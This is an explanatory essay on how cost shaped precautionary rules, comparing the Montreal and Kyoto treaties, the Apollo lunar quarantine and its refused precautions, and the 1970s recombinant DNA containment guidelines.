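Money is tighter. Rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch. During the negotiations, allAfrica reported that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Secretariat calls this adequate. The parties also discussed HFC-23, an especially potent gas, because atmospheric measurements do not match the emissions countries report. They encouraged countries to share their data and asked for more scientific analysis.

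When the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, which was part of the case for controlling them through the protocol. As with CFCs, the remaining difficulties are in uses where a replacement must meet strict safety standards. Makers of asthma inhalers are still introducing new propellants, and some aircraft fire-suppression systems have no fully workable alternative.

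## Does cost explain why the ozone treaty succeeded and the Kyoto climate treaty did not?

In 1997, ten years after the Montreal Protocol, governments met in Kyoto, Japan, and agreed on a treaty to limit the greenhouse gases that warm the planet. Rich countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, and developing countries promised no cuts. The United States had led the push for the ozone treaty, which its Senate approved unanimously. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it.

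Sunstein explains both outcomes by the costs and benefits that American officials expected for the United States. They supported the ozone treaty, which they expected to be worth far more than it cost, and rejected Kyoto, which they expected to cost more than it returned. He doesn't claim that senators studied economic models, only that they had a rough sense of the figures.

### The official figures

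The ozone figures come from EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which compared a world without controls to one that followed the Montreal Protocol and to one in which only the United States made the cuts. For Kyoto, Sunstein uses a model by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Policy | Cost to the US | Benefit to the US | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $21 billion | $3,575 billion | $170 |
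| Montreal cuts by the US alone | $21 billion | $1,373 billion | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $325 billion | $12 billion | 4 cents |
| Kyoto cuts by the US alone | $325 billion | About zero | About zero |

The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, which were worth about a fifth less.

Preventing deaths from skin cancer accounts for $3,440 billion of the $3,575 billion in benefits. The EPA expected ozone loss to kill about 3.7 million Americans born before 2075, and expected the treaty to prevent all but about 90,000 of those deaths. It valued each death prevented at $3 million. All the other benefits, such as fewer cataracts and better harvests, came to $135 billion, more than six times the cost, so by these estimates the treaty would have been worthwhile even if it had saved no lives.

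Acting alone was worth less to the United States than a treaty because other countries would have kept releasing CFCs. In the projections that Sunstein cites, the ozone layer would be 15.7% thinner by 2050 without controls, 10.4% thinner if only the United States acted and 1.9% thinner with the treaty. By 2100, American action alone would reduce the loss only from 50% to 49%.

Kyoto's benefit was small mainly because the treaty would have reduced warming so little. Nordhaus and Boyer calculated a reduction of 0.03°C by 2100, because the treaty didn't limit emissions from developing countries and required only modest cuts from rich ones. They also expected warming to hurt the United States less than most places, with 2.5°C of warming costing it 0.45% of national income, compared with 2.83% in western Europe and 4.93% in India.

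### Low cost or huge benefit?

If the ozone treaty had cost ten times as much, $210 billion, it would still have returned $17 in benefits for every dollar spent, and the United States would have gained more than $6 per dollar by acting alone. If Kyoto had cost a tenth as much, its $32.5 billion cost would still have exceeded its $12 billion in benefits.

On these figures, the size of the ozone treaty's benefit mattered much more than its low cost. If the treaty had brought only Kyoto's $12 billion benefit, even a cost of $21 billion would have been too high. Kyoto, at its full cost, would have returned $11 per dollar if its benefit had been as large as the ozone treaty's.

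That result depends on the discount rate, which is the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a benefit for each year people must wait for it. Most of the skin cancer deaths lay many decades away. The EPA chose 2% a year and also assumed that the value of preventing a death would rise by about 1.5% a year as people grew richer, so the two nearly cancelled out. It also tested other rates, counting only the deaths prevented:

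| Discount rate | Benefit (billions) | Cost (billions) | Benefit per dollar | Benefit per dollar if the cost were ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $43,214 | $60 | $720 | $72 |
| 1% | $10,908 | $35 | $312 | $31 |
| 2% | $3,440 | $21 | $164 | $16 |
| 6% | $54 | $5 | $11 | $1.08 |

At a 6% discount rate, the ozone treaty was still a good bargain, but it would barely have broken even if it had cost ten times as much. So for someone who cared much less about the distant future, the treaty was clearly worthwhile only because precaution was cheap.

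The cost figure is uncertain too. The $21 billion estimate assumes that companies would adopt new methods quickly, and the EPA's estimate for slow adoption was $40 billion. Neither figure includes temporary layoffs. Benedick (2005), the American negotiator, told the Senate that the treaty imposed "substantial short-term economic costs" to guard against unproven dangers. He had some reason to stress how bold his treaty was, but he was right that companies had to pay long before anyone could see the benefit.

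The EPA finished this analysis in August 1988, after the United States had signed the treaty and the Senate had approved it, so these exact figures can't have been the basis for the decision. But the White House economists' study came earlier and reached the same general conclusion.

Freezing CFC use at its 1986 level would have cost $7 billion and brought $3,314 billion in benefits, 93% of the full treaty's projected total. The stricter full treaty was projected to add $14 billion in costs and $261 billion in benefits. This was still an excellent return, but a government that wanted only the cheapest effective precaution could have stopped at the freeze, which the Europeans were proposing.

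### Britain and France

The evidence that cost mattered is stronger for Europe. Ozone loss threatened light-skinned people most, so Britain could expect some of the same health benefits from a treaty as the United States, but its producers had more to lose. European companies had become the main source of CFCs after the American spray can ban, and Britain, France and Italy led the European Community in urging governments to "wait and learn". When American officials warned in 1985 that the ozone layer might collapse suddenly, European leaders accused them of scaremongering. As late as 1987, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, the European industry would accept a limit only if it left room for some growth. The treaty's 50% cut was a compromise with the Americans, who wanted 95%.

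Three years later the European Community was asking for a firm timetable to end CFC production by 2000. By then the evidence against CFCs had become much stronger, and Imperial Chemical Industries, whose interests the British government had protected, had come to see a commercial opportunity in substitutes. Sunstein reports both changes, and it's hard to say which mattered more. But the company's view changed after the treaty had begun to create a market for substitutes.

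On climate change the two sides swapped positions, with European governments pressing for cuts and the United States resisting. Sunstein argues that Kyoto was cheap for Europe. By 1997 Germany's emissions were 10% below their 1990 level, largely because East German industry had collapsed, and Britain's were 5% below. Both countries had a target of 8% below 1990. Russia had only to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen by 30%, so it could sell its spare permits.

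This somewhat understates Europe's commitment. The European Union redistributed its 8% cut among its members, and *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) lists targets of 21% for Germany and 12.5% for Britain. In 2005 the Union was still 6.5 percentage points short of its overall goal. Europe also expected more damage from warming than the United States did, so the expected benefits could explain its support for Kyoto as well as low cost could.

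### What happened to countries that stayed out

A treaty that restricts production in some countries can move it to others, which economists call leakage. DuPont warned that other manufacturers might move CFC production to countries that had not signed.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with leakage by barring members from trading CFCs with non-members. A company gained little by moving its factory to a country outside the treaty, because it could no longer sell to members. The ban also gave governments a reason to join. In the earlier two-country example, a country paid 3 for a precaution that brought it a benefit of 2, so it lost 1 by acting. If staying outside the treaty would cost it more than 1 in lost trade, it would do better to join. The pressure grew as more countries joined, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change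 Treaty*, credits the ozone treaty's success to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement.

Kyoto had no such penalty. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must require deep cuts and get countries to join and comply, and that Kyoto failed on all three counts. The United States stayed out, partly because it feared leakage. Canada joined and promised a 6% cut, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above the target and its government had given up on meeting it. After the United States withdrew, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land before they would ratify.

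Trade threats can change a powerful country's behaviour. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization, which judges trade disputes, ruled against them. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, a politically sensitive choice because Florida had decided the 2000 presidential election. President Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

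Governments couldn't simply copy the ozone treaty's trade rule for greenhouse gases. A customs officer can identify a cylinder of CFC-12, but two identical steel beams from the same country may have caused very different emissions, depending on how the steelmakers got their electricity. Barrett considered charging importers for the emissions behind their goods. This would reduce leakage, but countries outside the treaty could still benefit from its cuts without making their own. Harsher trade restrictions could push them to join, but the threat might not seem credible or fair to other countries. He proposed separate treaties for different gases and industries. The Kigali Amendment did something similar when it put HFCs, which Kyoto also covered, under the ozone treaty.

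The European Union has since introduced a border charge of this kind. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods have had to pay for the emissions from making these goods.

Barrett's explanation also depends partly on cost. Members of the ozone treaty could afford to stop trading CFCs with non-members because the CFC industry was small. Cutting off trade in everything made with coal, oil or gas would hurt the countries that did it, so they would be much less likely to follow through.

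### Objections to the comparison

Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, objects to Sunstein's figures and to the idea that they shaped American policy. Magraw, an environmental lawyer who worked for the US government from 1992 to 2001, thinks estimates of Kyoto's costs and benefits are too speculative to use, because nobody can give a reliable probability for events such as a shift in the Gulf Stream. He also points out that Kyoto was meant as a first step. Developing countries refused to accept limits until rich countries had shown they would cut their own emissions, so part of Kyoto's value lay in the agreements that might follow.

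The 1987 ozone treaty was also a first step. Falkner (2005) calls it a partial solution that later developments transformed. But the EPA expected that first step to be worth having by itself, while Kyoto's supporters were relying on later steps.

Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, agree that countries respond to perceived costs and benefits but think Sunstein's figures understate the risk of catastrophe. The underlying model uses expected costs, so it treats a small chance of an enormous loss the same as a modest, certain one. They suggest treating emission cuts as insurance, which people buy even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back.

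Whether Kyoto would benefit the world as a whole also depends on how countries make the cuts. Sunstein reports that the treaty would leave the world between $119 billion and $242 billion worse off. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, found that its total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible. The two results are compatible. In Nordhaus and Boyer's model, letting every country trade emission permits lowers the world's cost to $59 billion, which is less than the $96 billion benefit. A better design could therefore have made Kyoto worthwhile for the world, though the United States would still have paid $91 billion for $12 billion in benefits.

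Magraw's second complaint is that politics, rather than any widely accepted cost-benefit analysis, mostly set American climate policy in his time. Congress disliked regulation, the Senate rarely approved environmental treaties of any kind, and the Bush administration disliked binding treaties and had close ties to the oil industry. When a member of Magraw's staff asked Bush why he would not sign, the president reportedly answered, "It wouldn't be cool." The Senate never voted on Kyoto itself. The 95–0 vote often described as its rejection of the treaty was on a resolution passed in 1997, before the negotiations had finished.

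Much of this is compatible with Sunstein's argument. The 1997 resolution opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries, and both objections concern cost. But politicians could choose which cost estimate to believe, which is harder to reconcile with his argument. An early Clinton administration study estimated that Kyoto would add $70–110 a year to the average family's energy bills, while an industry-funded study put the loss at $2,700 per household. Sunstein considers the second figure wildly inflated, but it received a lot of publicity. If senators believed it because they already opposed the treaty, then their opposition partly explains why they thought the treaty would be so expensive.

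Magraw also gives the example of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets rules for the use of the oceans. The military, industry, environmental groups and two presidents all wanted the Senate to approve it, but the Senate had not done so when he wrote. No powerful group stood to lose from the treaty, which suggests that low cost to organised interests isn't enough to get a treaty approved.

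Sunstein himself raises California as a difficulty, because the state adopted a rule that looked expensive and brought its citizens little direct benefit. In 2006 it required a cut of about 25% from the emissions it expected in 2020, although its action alone would have no measurable effect on the climate. He suggests that Californians were gambling that others would follow and that new technology would lower the cost. The state reached its target in 2016, four years early.

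The discovery of the ozone hole further complicates the cost explanation. Maxwell and Briscoe say that the hole was a "political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", because it alarmed the public in a way that a declining trend would not have. Historians disagree about how much it affected the negotiators. The EPA left the latest findings about the hole out of its analysis and still found enormous benefits, so the economic case didn't depend on them. Climate change had no equally simple picture, so the ozone treaty may have had an advantage that a comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

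Two treaties are too few to separate all the influences on their outcomes. CFCs came from a few companies, while greenhouse gases come from almost every power station, car and farm. The science was more uncertain for climate change, and the politics of the 1990s were more partisan. Europe and the United States swapped sides between the two treaties, which makes it harder to explain either position by a lasting national attitude to the environment. The comparison doesn't show whether expected costs, expected benefits or powerful industries caused the swap.

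### Have cheap solar panels brought stricter rules?

Sunstein predicted that the American position would not change unless the perceived benefits of cutting emissions rose or the perceived costs fell, perhaps because of new technology. That technology has since arrived, with solar panels and lithium-ion batteries each costing roughly 90% less by 2025 than in 2010. Cheap substitutes can now replace fossil fuels in generating much of the world's electricity, as they could replace CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s.

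American climate rules have weakened anyway. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that succeeded Kyoto, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power. The same month, the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on car emissions.

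Other governments have tightened their targets, with some hesitation. In September 2025 China promised to bring its emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035, its first promise of an absolute cut. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so, like DuPont in 1986, it stands to gain from selling the substitutes, in this case for fossil fuels. In December 2025 the European Union agreed to target a 90% cut from 1990 levels by 2040, but it let its members count some foreign carbon credits toward the target and delayed a new carbon price on heating and road fuel by a year.

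This is weak evidence that cheaper precaution reliably leads to stricter rules, though nobody knows what China or Europe would have promised if solar panels had stayed expensive. Cheap solar power also solves only part of the problem. Steel, cement and long-distance flights are still hard to make clean, and the owner of a coal mine can't switch to selling solar panels as easily as DuPont could switch to a new refrigerant. Where solar power is already the cheapest choice, people buy it without a rule, so governments have less reason to pass one.

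## What did lunar quarantine cost Apollo, and which precautions were refused?

NASA alone paid for the Apollo quarantine, while companies and their customers paid for the ozone rules. The sum was small for an agency spending about $5 billion a year. But NASA was much more willing to spend money than to exceed its weight limit, miss its deadline or endanger the three astronauts.

### How outside agencies forced the issue

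Some biologists worried that microbes might live just under the Moon's surface, return with the astronauts and spread among people, animals or plants that had no resistance to them. The Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences, which advised NASA, warned of this danger in 1960 and again in 1962, when it recommended quarantine for both the astronauts and their samples. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter 2001) describes how NASA paid little attention to either warning. Even the astronomer Carl Sagan, who was among the most worried, thought harmful lunar life extremely unlikely, but he feared that any such microbes would "multiply explosively" on Earth.

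Senator Margaret Chase Smith raised the risk of contamination from the Moon at a budget hearing in April 1963, and NASA promised studies. But in February 1964, when engineers at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston first planned a place to open the boxes of Moon rock, they proposed a clean room about ten feet square. The room would have kept the rocks clean but would not have contained anything harmful they carried.

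That July, officials responsible for health, farming and wildlife met scientists and NASA staff. They concluded that nobody could rule out life on the Moon and that the astronauts should spend at least three weeks in isolation.

These agencies had legal powers. The Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, could make and enforce rules to keep disease out of the country. In September 1965 James Goddard, who ran the service's Communicable Disease Center, told NASA in Houston that officials would not let the astronauts back into the United States unless NASA drastically changed its recovery plans. The engineers replied that material near the Moon's surface must be sterile, but Goddard didn't accept this. He thought the quarantine might cost $50 million and last four years. His side considered the money justified, according to the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification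 of Martian Samples* (2002).

NASA gave way on the principle and in 1966 set up an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination (the bringing of foreign organisms to Earth). The regulators insisted on removing the word "advisory" from the committee's name, but they gave up much of their power in an agreement of August 1967. They promised to do nothing that would affect the Moon programme unless the committee, which included NASA, was unanimous. NASA promised to consult the committee before weakening containment, except where the safe conduct of a mission required it.

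### The money

By October 1965 the engineers had a full plan for a Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, with rooms for the crew and sealed cabinets for the rocks. Quarantine had raised the estimate for the building from $6.5 million to $9.1 million. The table compares the main figures with the $5.012 billion NASA requested for the 1967 budget year.

| Item | Cost | Share of NASA's request |
|---|---|---|
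| Increase in the building estimate due to quarantine | $2.6 million | 0.05% |
| Whole building | $9.1 million | 0.18% |
| Laboratory equipment | $7 million | 0.14% |
| Running costs for a year | $1.6 million | 0.03% |
| Goddard's figure for the whole quarantine programme | $50 million | 1% |

The $2.6 million is a rough estimate of the cost quarantine added. The true increase may have been several times larger, because an earlier plan had jumped from about $9 million to more than $23 million when the engineers first included containment. None of these figures includes the recovery ships or the weeks that geologists spent waiting for their samples. But much of the laboratory would have been built even without any fear of germs, since only a quarter of the floor space was for isolating the crew and two-thirds was for the samples.

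The strongest evidence that the quarantine was cheap is that even Goddard's $50 million, spread over four years, would have taken about a quarter of one per cent of NASA's budget each year.

But Congress voted on construction separately from the rest of the budget, and the laboratory was two-thirds of what the Houston centre wanted for new buildings that year. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions, describes a hearing on 1 March 1966 where Donald Rumsfeld, then a congressman, suspected NASA of using the laboratory as a first step toward larger spending. James Fulton, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee, thought existing laboratories could do the work. The following week the subcommittee removed the laboratory from the bill.

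NASA responded by surveying other sites. From a list of 27, it sent teams to eight in a single week and reported that none would do without extensive rebuilding. Fulton complained that NASA had packed the teams with people who favoured Houston. His complaint had some merit, since *Lunar Receiving Laboratory Project History* (Mangus and Larsen, 2004) found that NASA staff had privately described the survey as "essentially politically oriented". The subcommittee heard the case again on 31 March and restored the money. The House passed the bill in May with the full $9.1 million, but the Senate cut the laboratory to $8.1 million. To make up the difference, the builders made the laboratory 3,800 square feet smaller, put the crew's quarters in the main building and installed one vacuum system instead of the planned two.

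Members of Congress argued about putting the laboratory in Houston and about duplicating existing facilities, but hardly any attacked the quarantine itself. Carter found none willing to go on record against protecting the Earth from deadly germs, although Fulton came close when he told the House, "We simply have no facts".

The quarantine also helped NASA get the laboratory it wanted in Houston. Engineers there had planned a laboratory for lunar rocks before they had to plan for germs, and the need to isolate astronauts near their doctors and engineers became a main argument for building it there. The Public Health Service supported the request in Congress. NASA was a little like DuPont in that it resisted a rule and still gained from part of it.

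### The precautions that NASA refused

The laboratory could protect the Earth only if no microbes escaped on the way there. The Apollo capsule landed in the Pacific, and three features of the plan could have let microbes out.

The original idea was to lift the closed capsule onto an aircraft carrier and open it inside a sealed enclosure, but in October 1966 planners found that no American carrier had a deck crane rated to lift it in high seas with the crew inside. Recovery at sea was already dangerous, and the astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 when his capsule sank. The committee agreed that the crew could climb out into a raft, provided they wore sealed suits called biological isolation garments.

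The capsule also vented its cabin air at about 10,000 feet during the descent. A filter for that air would have weighed 30 pounds, which the engineers considered too heavy. By comparison, NASA was planning to bring home about 53 pounds of samples. After splashdown, another valve drew fresh air through the cabin and blew it out over the ocean. In October 1968 the committee asked NASA to develop a filter and an extra fan for this valve. Donald Slayton, who directed the flight crews, objected that a filter would let carbon dioxide build up and make the cabin unbearably hot within about ten minutes.

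The third gap was a written rule that human life came before quarantine. The staff would break quarantine if the capsule began to sink, if fire broke out in the crew's quarters, or if an astronaut needed treatment that the laboratory could not give. Sagan and the biologist Cyrus Levinthal objected to the rule. A sign of lunar infection might well have been an astronaut falling gravely ill, and under the rule the staff would then have sent him to a hospital.

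By 1969 the schedule determined the decisions. During a month-long rehearsal that March, containment failed at least once in every section of the laboratory. On 7 April David Sencer, the committee's chairman, wrote to the head of NASA that the regulators could not certify the laboratory without drastic changes, and he listed 22. He also protested that opening the capsule at sea defeated the purpose of containment. But Apollo Explorer reports that the committee had considered recommending a delay to the first landing and decided against it. It asked for the filter on the first mission only if fitting one would not delay the launch.

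NASA's engineers reconsidered the filter and a stronger lifting ring, and in May they refused both for the first mission. Instead, they proposed that the astronauts vacuum up the dust. Air pressure would keep it from drifting into the command module, and the canisters that absorbed carbon dioxide would trap particles during the journey home. The committee accepted this plan. Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences, had already written that the programme was moving "at a pace which we can not stop".

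One refused precaution was a test of the laboratory with the microbe that causes Q fever, an illness that disables people for several days but seldom kills them. John Hodge, who had inspected the laboratory for NASA, suggested the test. NASA's managers objected strongly, and the committee also advised against it because it might make much of Houston ill. The last certificate of readiness was signed less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down, and no inspector had gone back to check that NASA had made the changes.

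### How well the quarantine worked

The crew left isolation on 11 August 1969 in good health, and technicians found nothing harmful in the rocks. This is little evidence that the quarantine worked, because a leaky one would have had the same result if there were no germs to contain.

Using archival records, the historian Dagomar Degroot concluded in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (*Isis*, 2023) that the quarantine protocol looked like a success "only because it was not needed". Sealed cabinets and sterilising machines in the laboratory cracked or leaked, exposing 24 workers to lunar material, according to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*. NASA kept most of this from the public. Degroot also found that officials knew their quarantine would probably fail against a real lunar microbe but still presented it as dependable, according to History News Network's *Science Historian*.

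The National Research Council had reached a harsh verdict before Degroot. In 2002, while advising NASA on samples from Mars, it judged the quarantine a failure. It concluded that any lethal organisms from the Moon would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston. Its chronology describes a cut glove that exposed 11 people during work on the Apollo 12 rocks. Some others who might have been exposed left before guards arrived to detain them.

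Those people had some excuse. Most thought the Moon was sterile, and they knew the capsule had already been open to the ocean. According to the National Research Council, this obvious gap made the rules in Houston harder to take seriously, and many breaches went unreported. Before the flight, Vishniac had argued that venting and opening the capsule would make the rest of the quarantine pointless.

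NASA spent its money on the laboratory, at the end of the chain, where it could do the least good because microbes could already have escaped at sea. To use invented numbers, if a lunar microbe had an 80% chance of escaping at sea and, failing that, a 50% chance of escaping from the laboratory, its overall chance of escape would be 90%. Making the laboratory perfect would lower that only to 80%, while closing the gap at sea would lower it to 50%.

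### Was NASA right to refuse?

Most scientists thought the danger was negligible because the Moon has no air, its surface is exposed to the Sun's ultraviolet light and other radiation, and its temperature swings between extreme heat and cold. Many geologists resented giving up rock to be fed to mice and seedlings. Christopher Kraft, who ran flight operations, later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". If most scientists were right, NASA was sensible to refuse any precaution that put the crew in real danger, and perhaps even the laboratory was a waste.

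In March 1966 George Mueller, the head of manned space flight, told Congress that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in a hundred million. Later that year he told Congress it was one in a billion. He attributed both figures to biologists, but nobody had the data to calculate either.

If lunar contamination would have killed all 3.4 billion people then alive, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of it amounts to 34 expected deaths. The EPA later valued each death prevented at $3 million, or about $0.9 million in 1966 money. At that value, a perfect quarantine would have been worth about $31 million, more than the $16 million planned for the laboratory and its equipment but less than Goddard's $50 million. At odds of one in a billion, it would have been worth only $3 million. A leaky quarantine would have been worth less in either case, though counting the people who would never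 have been born would raise every figure enormously.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the rule that put the crew first. If lifting the closed capsule had a one in ten chance of killing all three astronauts, the expected deaths would be 0.3. Even a one in a billion chance of a lunar plague would mean 3.4 expected deaths, so lifting the capsule would save lives on average if it removed more than about a tenth of the plague risk.

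NASA's managers didn't reason like this, probably because most of them thought the true chance was zero. It's hard to blame them, because they had seen a capsule sink, and a probability estimate that changed tenfold within months was a weak reason to risk three lives. But they took risks with the Earth even though they had told Congress that they "must not take any risks" with it.

### Buying a building and changing a flight

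| Precaution | What NASA would give up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with quarantine | About $16 million, including equipment | Built, with a smaller budget |
| Three weeks of isolation | Crew time | Kept for Apollo 11, 12 and 14 |
| Isolation garments | Comfort | Apollo 11 only; Apollo 12 used respirators |
| Filter for air vented in descent | 30 pounds of weight | Refused |
| Filter for the cabin after landing | Cooling and breathable air | Waived for the first landing |
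| Lifting the capsule unopened | Crew safety | Refused |
| Delaying the landing until all was ready | President Kennedy's deadline | Never formally proposed |

Apollo's dollar costs are evidence against the stringency claim, that cost decides how strict an early rule is. NASA paid millions for a laboratory but refused a 30-pound filter that would surely have cost far less to buy and would have closed one of the gaps that made the laboratory nearly useless.

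The claim holds up much better when we count everything NASA had to give up, not just money. Taxpayers paid for the building, and a million dollars more or less would not have stopped a launch. The other measures affected the flight itself, which had little weight to spare and a deadline at the end of the decade, and the people who controlled the flight could refuse them. Every precaution in the table was aimed at the same hazard, so differences in how likely people thought it was can't explain why NASA accepted some and refused others. How much each one would have protected the Earth doesn't explain it either, because the gaps at sea were at least as dangerous as the ones in Houston.

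The argument would be circular if it called a measure expensive only because NASA refused it. The crane ratings and the weight of the filter avoid this problem because anyone could check them. Slayton's figures on heat and carbon dioxide are weaker evidence because they came from the side that wanted to refuse.

NASA had also made precautions more expensive by delaying. It ignored warnings in 1960 and 1962, when the spacecraft was at an early stage, and Mueller admitted to Congress that NASA should have recognised the need for a laboratory in 1961. By the time the committee reopened the question of the capsule in 1968, Houston was committed to its mission plan and could change little. This is Collingridge's dilemma within a single project, except that NASA had been warned early.

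NASA ended the quarantine in April 1971, after tests on rocks from three missions had found no life. The National Research Council later expected a strict quarantine to be easier for Mars samples, because a robot would bring them home, with no crew to protect and no presidential deadline to meet. It still advised NASA to organize the project so that managers could not overrule the quarantine for operational convenience.

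## What did containment rules cost early genetic engineering?

The lunar quarantine protected against germs from one possible source, which NASA controlled. In genetic engineering, any university laboratory could create the hazard. Biologists therefore wrote rules that were strict for the experiments they feared most and lenient for the rest. These rules probably delayed research by two or three years at most. It is less clear whether they lasted because they were a light burden, or became a light burden because biologists had planned to loosen them.

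### Joining DNA from two organisms

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. In a typical experiment of the 1970s, a researcher used an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries in addition to its main chromosome. The researcher cut DNA from another organism, such as a frog, with the same enzyme. The enzyme left "sticky" ends, so pieces from the two sources joined when mixed. The researcher then put the new loop into a bacterium, which copied the added gene every time it divided. A bacterium might also be able to make a useful protein, such as insulin, from an added gene.

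The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. Other strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with nearby bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that this could put cancer genes into a bacterium that lives in people. Berg postponed that step indefinitely.

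Others worried about bacteria that would resist antibiotics or make botulinum toxin. One scientist feared that *E. coli* able to digest cellulose would remove the roughage from people's diets and cause bowel disease. Nobody had evidence that any of this would happen, but by 1973 the new enzymes had made the technique easy. Berg later said it could have been a high school experiment, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for an institute that works on AI risk.

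### From a pause to a set of rules

Scientists at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of recombinant DNA, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues), asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee asked only for care in work with other animal DNA.

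They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists would have to postpone or perhaps abandon some worthwhile work. According to Grace, they kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. This supports the stringency claim, because the expected burden on researchers influenced how strict the moratorium was. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

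In February 1975 about 150 scientists, 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. After three and a half days they voted to end the pause and resume most of the work under safeguards. The day after the conference, a new advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted its conclusions as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The committee then spent more than a year working out detailed guidelines, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976. The fullest account of the meeting is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Fredrickson (1991), who directed NIH during most of the dispute.

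American law normally required an environmental assessment before a federal action like issuing the guidelines. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) explains that Fredrickson issued them before the assessment because dangerous organisms were more likely to escape while there were no rules. It also calls any serious environmental harm "entirely speculative". The guidelines were therefore precautionary. NIH could enforce them because it paid for much of the research.

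### Matching the precaution to the danger

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment kept microbes inside the laboratory, and NIH defined four levels of it:

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital's diagnostic laboratory |
| P2 | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that sprays droplets into the air |
| P3 | Air pressure below that of the rest of the building, so that air flows in; more work inside cabinets |
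| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks and showers, and sealed cabinets that workers reach into through attached gloves |

Biological containment meant using microbes that would die if they escaped the laboratory. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used ordinary K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses. EK2 required a weakened strain, such as one that needed nutrients scarce in nature or died on contact with bile. Its makers had to show in laboratory tests that the added genes would almost never survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they also had to test the strain in animals, including humans or other primates.

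NIH assigned each type of experiment a P level and an EK level, depending mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. It also banned a few experiments altogether, which *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, give microbes the genes for the most powerful toxins or release any recombinant organism into the environment. They also could not grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, although the committee could make exceptions for work of direct benefit to society.

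Researchers could use a safer host to make up for a less secure laboratory, or the reverse. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* gives the example of a purified piece of DNA from a virus that does not cause cancer. With existing bacteria and plasmids, the experiment needed a moderate-risk laboratory, similar to the later P3, with lowered air pressure and filters on the vacuum lines. With a safer host, it could go ahead in a low-risk laboratory, similar to P2, where the main requirements were limited access, safety cabinets for some procedures and a ban on pipetting by mouth.

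This could be equally safe. As an invented example, if one bacterium in 100,000 escapes from the better laboratory and one in 1,000 from the simpler one, and an ordinary bacterium has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving outside and a weakened one a 1 in 10,000 chance, then one in ten million escapes and survives whether ordinary bacteria are kept in the better laboratory or weakened ones in the simpler one. The multiplication works only if the two barriers fail independently. If a technician picked up a tube of ordinary bacteria by mistake, the simpler laboratory would be the only protection.

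A weakened strain was therefore a kind of substitute, because it copied DNA as an ordinary strain did but with less hazard. It also saved a university the cost of building a special room. Like most CFC replacements, it was developed after people had decided to restrict the original. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, championed the idea at Asilomar, and a group of scientists stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying DNA.

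### What the rules cost

The moratorium is better remembered than the restrictions that followed, but it burdened researchers less. It lasted about seven months and covered two kinds of experiment, while NIH did not substantially relax the later restrictions until the end of 1978.

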